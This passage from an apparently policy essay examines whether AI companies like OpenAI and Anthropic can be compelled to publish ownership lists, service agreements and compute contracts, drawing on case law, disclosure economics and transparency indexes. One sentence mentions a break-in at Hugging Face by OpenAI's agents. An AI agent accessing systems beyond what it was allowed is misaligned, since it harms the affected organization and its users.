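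A records request might do better if it asked for what OpenAI has sent Bonta's office since the review, rather than for records of the review itself. Under the restructuring agreements, the office receives notices of certain changes and the contract behind the safety committee's approval right because it supervises a charity, whether or not it is investigating anything. California law also opens the reports that charities file with the attorney general to public inspection, although documents that are not exclusively about charitable purposes stay closed. The office could still claim that the documents belong to an investigation, contain trade secrets, or are better kept private in the public interest. Nobody seems to have tested the argument for disclosure.

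Delaware agencies may also refuse requests from anyone who is not a citizen of the state. Logan (2025), writing as Delaware's chief deputy attorney general, upheld such a refusal, citing a 2013 Supreme Court decision that allows states to do this. Only Delaware citizens therefore have a right to request the records of Jennings's review. A campaigner could ask a Delaware citizen to send the request, but Delaware, too, exempts investigation files.

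### Applying the rules to three documents

Campaigners have asked for very different kinds of documents. No court has ruled on a demand for any of the three below, so the answers in the table are inferences from the cases above.

| Document | Strongest objection | Would redaction help? | Would delay help? | Would totals do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list of owners and their votes | Privacy of small investors | Yes, for their names | Very little | Yes, for employees and small holders |
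| The services agreement between OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC | Public-records exemptions | Yes, for technical details | Very little | No, because the wording matters |
| A contract for computing capacity | Trade secrets | Yes, for prices and technical terms | Yes, once the prices are out of date | Yes, for most public questions |

#### Owners and their votes

Under settled law, a company can't claim a trade secret in something already public. This removes much of the objection to publishing a list of OpenAI's owners, because the stakes of the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft have been public since the restructuring, and the PBC's charter describes the voting rights of each class of shares.

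OpenAI might claim the size of an unannounced stake as a trade secret, but it would have to explain how a competitor could profit from knowing it. A compelled-speech objection is also weak, because a list of shareholders contains facts about the company's own structure. The conflict-minerals case suggests that a law would face a much stricter test if it made OpenAI describe itself as "controlled by insiders" instead of listing who holds which votes.

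That leaves the privacy of employees and small investors, which a threshold such as New York's 5% would mostly protect. New York's public-records law also protects companies less than FOIA does. To withhold commercial information like this, a company generally has to show that disclosure would substantially injure its competitive position. If the state's new AI office does not publish the ownership lists it will collect from January 2027, a journalist who requests them would have a decent case.

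#### The nonprofit's services agreement

The PBC helps the OpenAI Foundation for free under the Support and Services Agreement, so the agreement contains no price to keep secret, and the two parties do not compete. OpenAI itself told Bonta in its May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would have access to the PBC's technology, "personnel, and liquidity". A schedule describing particular systems might still contain trade secrets, but OpenAI could redact them.

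The First Amendment would be a bigger problem if the state asked OpenAI to explain whether the Foundation gets enough help. The explanation would call for an opinion, as the social media reports in *X Corp.* did. Asking for the text of an existing contract would be safer, though courts haven't settled whether a contract between a charity and its own company counts as commercial speech.

The strongest objection is that the restructuring agreements do not require OpenAI to give Bonta a copy, and that the exemption for investigations covers any copy his staff obtained during their review. But the exemption generally lets him withhold a record without forbidding him to release it, so he could publish the agreement himself unless another law or a promise of confidentiality prevents it. He could also ask OpenAI to publish it as a condition of his consent the next time the company wants his consent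 to something. If OpenAI agreed, it would have trouble later calling the disclosure a taking or compelled speech.

#### A contract for computing capacity

The coalition that asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras also wanted him to compel OpenAI to produce documents about conflicts of interest, ArcaMax reported. A company has its best trade-secret claim in a contract of this kind, because competitors could use the price per unit of computing, the delivery dates and the performance guarantees. The supplier would have its own claim, because its other customers would want the same price.

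The date of the contract matters too. When OpenAI signed with Cerebras, no law required it to publish the terms, but officials had not promised to keep them secret either. Under *Monsanto*, the lack of such a promise would usually weaken a takings claim. However, Monsanto had given its data to the government in exchange for a benefit, and OpenAI had made no such exchange. A law that covers only future contracts would be safer from challenge, although companies could still cite *Horne*.

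Delaying disclosure would help protect prices, because computing gets cheaper and a competitor can do little with a price from three years ago. Delay works less well for a contract that fixes prices for a decade. Totals reveal much less than individual prices do. Anthropic, for example, has published its total purchase commitments but blacked out the price of each group of chips in its contracts.

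The coalition's main question is whether OpenAI's leaders profited from the deal. To answer it, the public would need the deal's date and total value, the names of the insiders who held Cerebras shares, and a record of who approved the contract. None of this is likely to be a trade secret. In California, a company also loses its trade-secret privilege if secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. It is unclear how much evidence of a conflict of interest would meet that standard.

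## What publishing costs companies and what it gains the public

A disclosure duty can hold up in court and still be bad policy. It might help a company's rivals more than it helps the public, or produce long documents that nobody uses. Economists have tested some of these worries, mostly on European firms far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the results partly support both supporters and opponents of mandatory disclosure.

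### What companies could lose

Published accounts can hurt a company, as Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke explain in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019, revised 2025). Competitors can find out which markets are profitable and enter them, or spot a company that is short of money and undercut it. They can also use a company's research disclosures to help copy its products. Customers and suppliers can see its profit margin and bargain for a share of it. A company that expects to lose the profits from a new product this way has less reason to develop one.

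Firms read each other's accounts. Breuer and colleagues cite a survey of private European firms in which 61% worried about competitors downloading their financial statements, and 48% said they had downloaded a competitor's.

AI developers buy from a few powerful suppliers, so their biggest worry about publishing their finances may be that it would weaken their bargaining position. If a chip maker knew Anthropic's profit on each product, it could judge how large a price rise Anthropic would tolerate. But some of these suppliers also invest in the developers and already see confidential figures. Federal Trade Commission staff found that one cloud company tracked its AI partner's revenue every week. Publication would mostly help suppliers and rivals that don't have such access.

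Companies also warn that disclosure would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep a data center's layout secret, but a poor reason to hide a list of shareholders. Even some security information seems safe to publish in outline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 8 of 13 developers described how they protect their models from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

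Another argument is that heavy duties on listed companies encourage firms to stay private. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) studied American rules that apply only once a company's publicly traded shares pass a certain value. Companies tended to cluster just below those thresholds, and the paper used this pattern to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. But it found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

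The 4.1% figure can't apply to a company of Anthropic's size, because it would come to about $45 billion, and much of the work of preparing accounts costs roughly the same however valuable the company is. OpenAI's postponed offering is also weak evidence, since a company can have many reasons to wait. If a disclosure law covered private companies too, companies couldn't avoid it by staying private.

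Breuer and colleagues also point out that firms may cite competition to justify secrecy they want for other reasons. That suspicion is strongest when rivals could make little use of the information, such as the minutes of a vote on a director's conflict of interest.

### What investors and the public could gain

The benefits of disclosure for investors are fairly well established. Lipton (2018), a law professor, lists several: it deters fraud, makes prices more accurate, lets promising businesses raise money more cheaply, and stops insiders from profiting from information only they have.

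In 1964, the US Congress extended its disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), estimated that shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of unaffected listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1% between the law's proposal and the date it took effect. The law also introduced other shareholder protections, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference. Still, investors seem to have thought the rules were worth more than they cost.

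Lipton (2019), in *Not Everything is About Investors*, argues that people other than investors also need information about companies. Only the securities laws give Americans an overall picture of a company, and regulators, employees and local communities have long relied on reports written for investors. But Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have made it easier to raise money privately, so companies can now grow very large without publishing such reports. Reformers proposed disclosure for the wider public in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s. Both times, officials settled for disclosure to investors, expecting investors to protect everyone else's interests. Lipton thinks this compromise has failed, partly because investors use their better information to push managers toward profit at other people's expense.

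Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, proposes a disclosure duty for all large companies, whether or not they sell shares to the public. They would report on their finances, governance, treatment of workers and customers, political activity and effect on the environment. She would measure size by assets, employees and revenue. The asset test could cover well-funded AI startups whose revenue is below the threshold in California's SB 53.

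She also observes that people who want social information from a company have to present it as something investors need, which can distort the answer. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, for example, presented its worries about the charity's control of OpenAI to the SEC as a risk to investors.

Her argument fits AI companies well, because many of the people they could harm own no shares in them. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity also depend on two attorneys general to supervise it. Publishing what those officials receive in confidence would let the public check both the officials and the directors.

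*A Response to Calls for SEC-Mandated ESG Disclosure* (Rose 2021) criticizes proposals for the SEC to require companies to report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Rose argues that the ESG label covers so many subjects that it hides disputes legislators should settle first, such as what a corporation is for and how much power shareholders should have over the board. Ratings of companies' ESG performance are inconsistent for a similar reason, because each agency chooses its own topics and weights. Rose was not responding to Lipton's plan, but its list runs from tax payments to customers' privacy, so it is open to some of the same criticism.

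The demands on AI companies are mostly narrower. Requiring OpenAI to publish the contract that defines its safety committee's powers doesn't depend on deciding what a corporation is for. But Rose's question about lawsuits over false statements does apply here. Securities suits compensate only investors, so a law written for the public would need its own penalty.

### What happened when European firms had to publish

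The closest test of the companies' argument comes from the European Union, where private companies must publish accounts. Each country can let smaller firms publish only a short balance sheet, and countries set different size cut-offs. For much of 2000 to 2018, the period Breuer and colleagues studied, the highest cut-offs allowed were about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees. Firms above these limits had to publish their income and costs and describe their research and strategy.

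A size cut-off for mandatory reporting covers a larger share of firms in industries where firms tend to be large. The researchers calculated the share of each industry that would have to report under each country's rules, using the same Europe-wide range of firm sizes for every country so that local conditions couldn't distort the comparison. They compared those shares with the innovation that firms had reported confidentially in official surveys.

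Requiring another 10% of firms in an industry to publish their accounts was associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovated (from 40% to 38%, for example). The average firm also spent less on innovation, but total spending in the industry did not fall because a few mostly larger firms spent more. Those firms seem to have benefited from reading other firms' accounts, while the firms that had to publish were worse off. Reporting also made it easier for firms to raise money, but not by enough to offset the loss.

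Germany provided a second test. It had the same rules, but only 5% to 10% of the companies they covered complied until 2007, when the government introduced a central register and escalating fines. Compliance then rose above 90%, and more than 900,000 companies' accounts became public for the first time. Breuer and colleagues compared local industries where the reform affected many firms with those where it affected few. Innovation fell where more firms had to publish, and in Germany total local spending on innovation fell as well. The decline came largely from small markets with one or two firms, which had the most to lose from revealing how profitable they were.

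These are careful studies, but they measure innovation loosely. They count a firm as innovating if it introduces something new to the firm, even if competitors already sell it. The results were similar for products new to the whole market, which makes this less of a concern. The researchers don't claim to know whether society ended up better or worse off.

Supporters of publication sometimes make the opposite argument, that open accounts increase competition. Breuer (2021), in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?*, found evidence for this and that reporting duties helped spread ownership among more investors. After Breuer (2025) corrected errors in the program code, the evidence for both effects was weaker, and the evidence on whether new firms entered the market was mixed. Neither version showed clearly that industries used their resources more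 efficiently. The corrected results still suggest that compulsory audits keep some new firms out.

### Whether the results apply to AI giants

The European results are a poor guide to what would happen to OpenAI. The largest firms always had to publish, so the research compares smaller firms that had to report with smaller firms that didn't. The harm was greatest where accounts revealed a profitable niche that bigger competitors hadn't noticed, but Google already knows that people will pay for AI.

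One finding that matters for AI policy is that firms lose most when they have to publish and their rivals don't. If OpenAI had to publish detailed accounts while Google's AI spending stayed inside Alphabet's totals, Google would learn a lot about OpenAI while revealing little about its own AI business. A fair rule would therefore also require separate figures for AI units inside larger companies, including xAI inside SpaceX.

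The studies also examine the effects of publishing financial statements, not control rights. They give companies some support for hiding margins and research plans, but none for hiding who can appoint a director or stop a model's release.

There is almost no direct evidence of how publishing accounts affects large AI developers. Anthropic's accounts have been public for about six weeks, which is too short to see whether suppliers charge it more or rivals copy its plans. OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking since its 2025 accounts leaked, but so much else has happened that nobody can tell whether the leak had any effect.

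### When disclosure changes behavior

Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that many achieved little. In their account, a policy works when people come across the information while making a decision, understand it and act on it, and when the organization notices and responds. One of their main examples was the hygiene grades that Los Angeles began putting in restaurant windows in 1998. Diners can read the grade and walk away, which gives the restaurant a reason to clean its kitchen.

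The theory is plausible, but its best-known example has since lost much of its support. Earlier research found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that admissions fell because a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had raised them before the grades began. Neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading had the same apparent improvement.

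Ben-Shahar and Schneider are more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that compulsory disclosure usually fails because people don't read it, can't understand it, or face too many other disclosures at once, and that legislators keep requiring it because it seems to cost little and offends few people. Their main examples are documents for ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, whereas an AI company's prospectus has a different readership. Journalists and analysts worked through Anthropic's accounts and all 33 exhibits within weeks, and most people who learned anything from them did so secondhand.

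Where information appears can matter even if it is already public. Since 2010, American mine owners that report to the SEC have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published the same records. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these owners' mines with other mines and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. This is one of the better arguments for putting safety information in an AI company's annual report, where investors and directors will see it.

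Mine-safety citations can be counted, so a company has more trouble being vague about them than about its strategy or good intentions. Breuer and colleagues note that firms can combine figures or use boilerplate to make their reports less informative. Early benefit corporations often didn't publish their required reports at all. A demand for an existing contract, a vote count or an audited figure is much harder to answer with boilerplate than a demand to explain how the company serves humanity.

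Disclosure benefits the public only if someone can act on it. If OpenAI disclosed that its safety committee had no staff, a reader could do little alone, but California's attorney general could ask the OpenAI Foundation why, and voters could question the attorney general about it.

### What AI transparency indexes measure

Two indexes compare AI companies, but neither measures whether a company discloses who controls it. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 items, most of them about models, training data and use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the team searched public sources for information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

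The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5. Some of the drop may reflect a harder test, because the team replaced 55 of the items and made others stricter. But fewer companies were also willing to take part. The team contacted 23 and received reports from 7, compared with 14 the year before.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude from this range that openness is largely a company's own choice. That is partly right, but IBM has less to lose from disclosure than the leading developers do. It was one of only two companies to disclose its model's cost, about $10 million, which is a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing power in a quarter.

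The index's governance items cover whether a developer has a body that reviews models before release, whether it has published its whistleblower policy, and how it organizes the staff who build the model. Only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed how they organize those staff. No item concerns shareholders, the election of directors or investors' vetoes, so a company could score 100 without naming any of its owners.

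The "Governance & Accountability" category in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing, including a score for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 criteria. Seven outside experts review the evidence and choose their own weights, though not every expert grades every category.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
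| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C– | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D– | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 |

The structure indicator measures whether a company has enforceable commitments that put safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic's B is not a grade for openness about ownership. The evidence also dates from before Anthropic published its trust agreement in October. The lowest scores are hard to interpret because a company gets zero for anything it hasn't disclosed, even if it has a good policy that it keeps private.

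The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also isn't a neutral judge of OpenAI, because OpenAI subpoenaed both the institute and Encode, which one of the seven experts runs. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the subpoenas affected OpenAI's result.

### Four ways to disclose

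A legislature could compromise between full publication and none by delaying publication, asking only for totals, or having companies send the documents to a regulator or auditor instead.

| Design | What it protects | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Very little | The exact terms, and whether the company has described them honestly | That the company follows them |
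| Delayed publication | Current prices and plans | Past decisions and who benefited | Everything since the cut-off date |
| Totals only | Individual prices, terms and names | The scale of spending, debt or ownership, and how it changes | What the company put into each total |
| Regulator or auditor access | Nearly everything | That an inspection took place, and any published conclusion | The evidence and the inspector's diligence |

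Publishing control rights in full makes sense because their value depends on their exact wording. OpenAI would lose little by publishing the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, except for details about the company's security.

Delayed publication works for commercial contracts whose prices go out of date, but not for decisions that are hard to reverse. If OpenAI published its board's analysis of the restructuring three years afterwards, it would be useful to historians but too late for anyone who wanted to change the deal.

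Publishing totals is a good compromise for most questions about money. Readers can compare Anthropic's purchase commitments with its revenue without seeing the price of a chip. But a total can't show whether an insider profited from one of the contracts. Totals are also only as reliable as the accounts behind them, so an audit makes them much more useful. The cost of an audit may deter a small startup but would hardly matter to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

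Regulator access is the best choice for security details and ongoing negotiations, but the public can't tell a thorough inspector from a negligent one. Requiring the inspector to publish answers to fixed questions would help. The inspector could state how many times the safety committee had delayed a model, or whether any director with shares in Cerebras voted on its contract with OpenAI, without revealing the technical details or the price.

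The auditor's independence would matter a great deal, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that asks awkward questions. California's agreement with OpenAI avoids this problem for reviews of major changes to the company by having the attorney general choose the experts.
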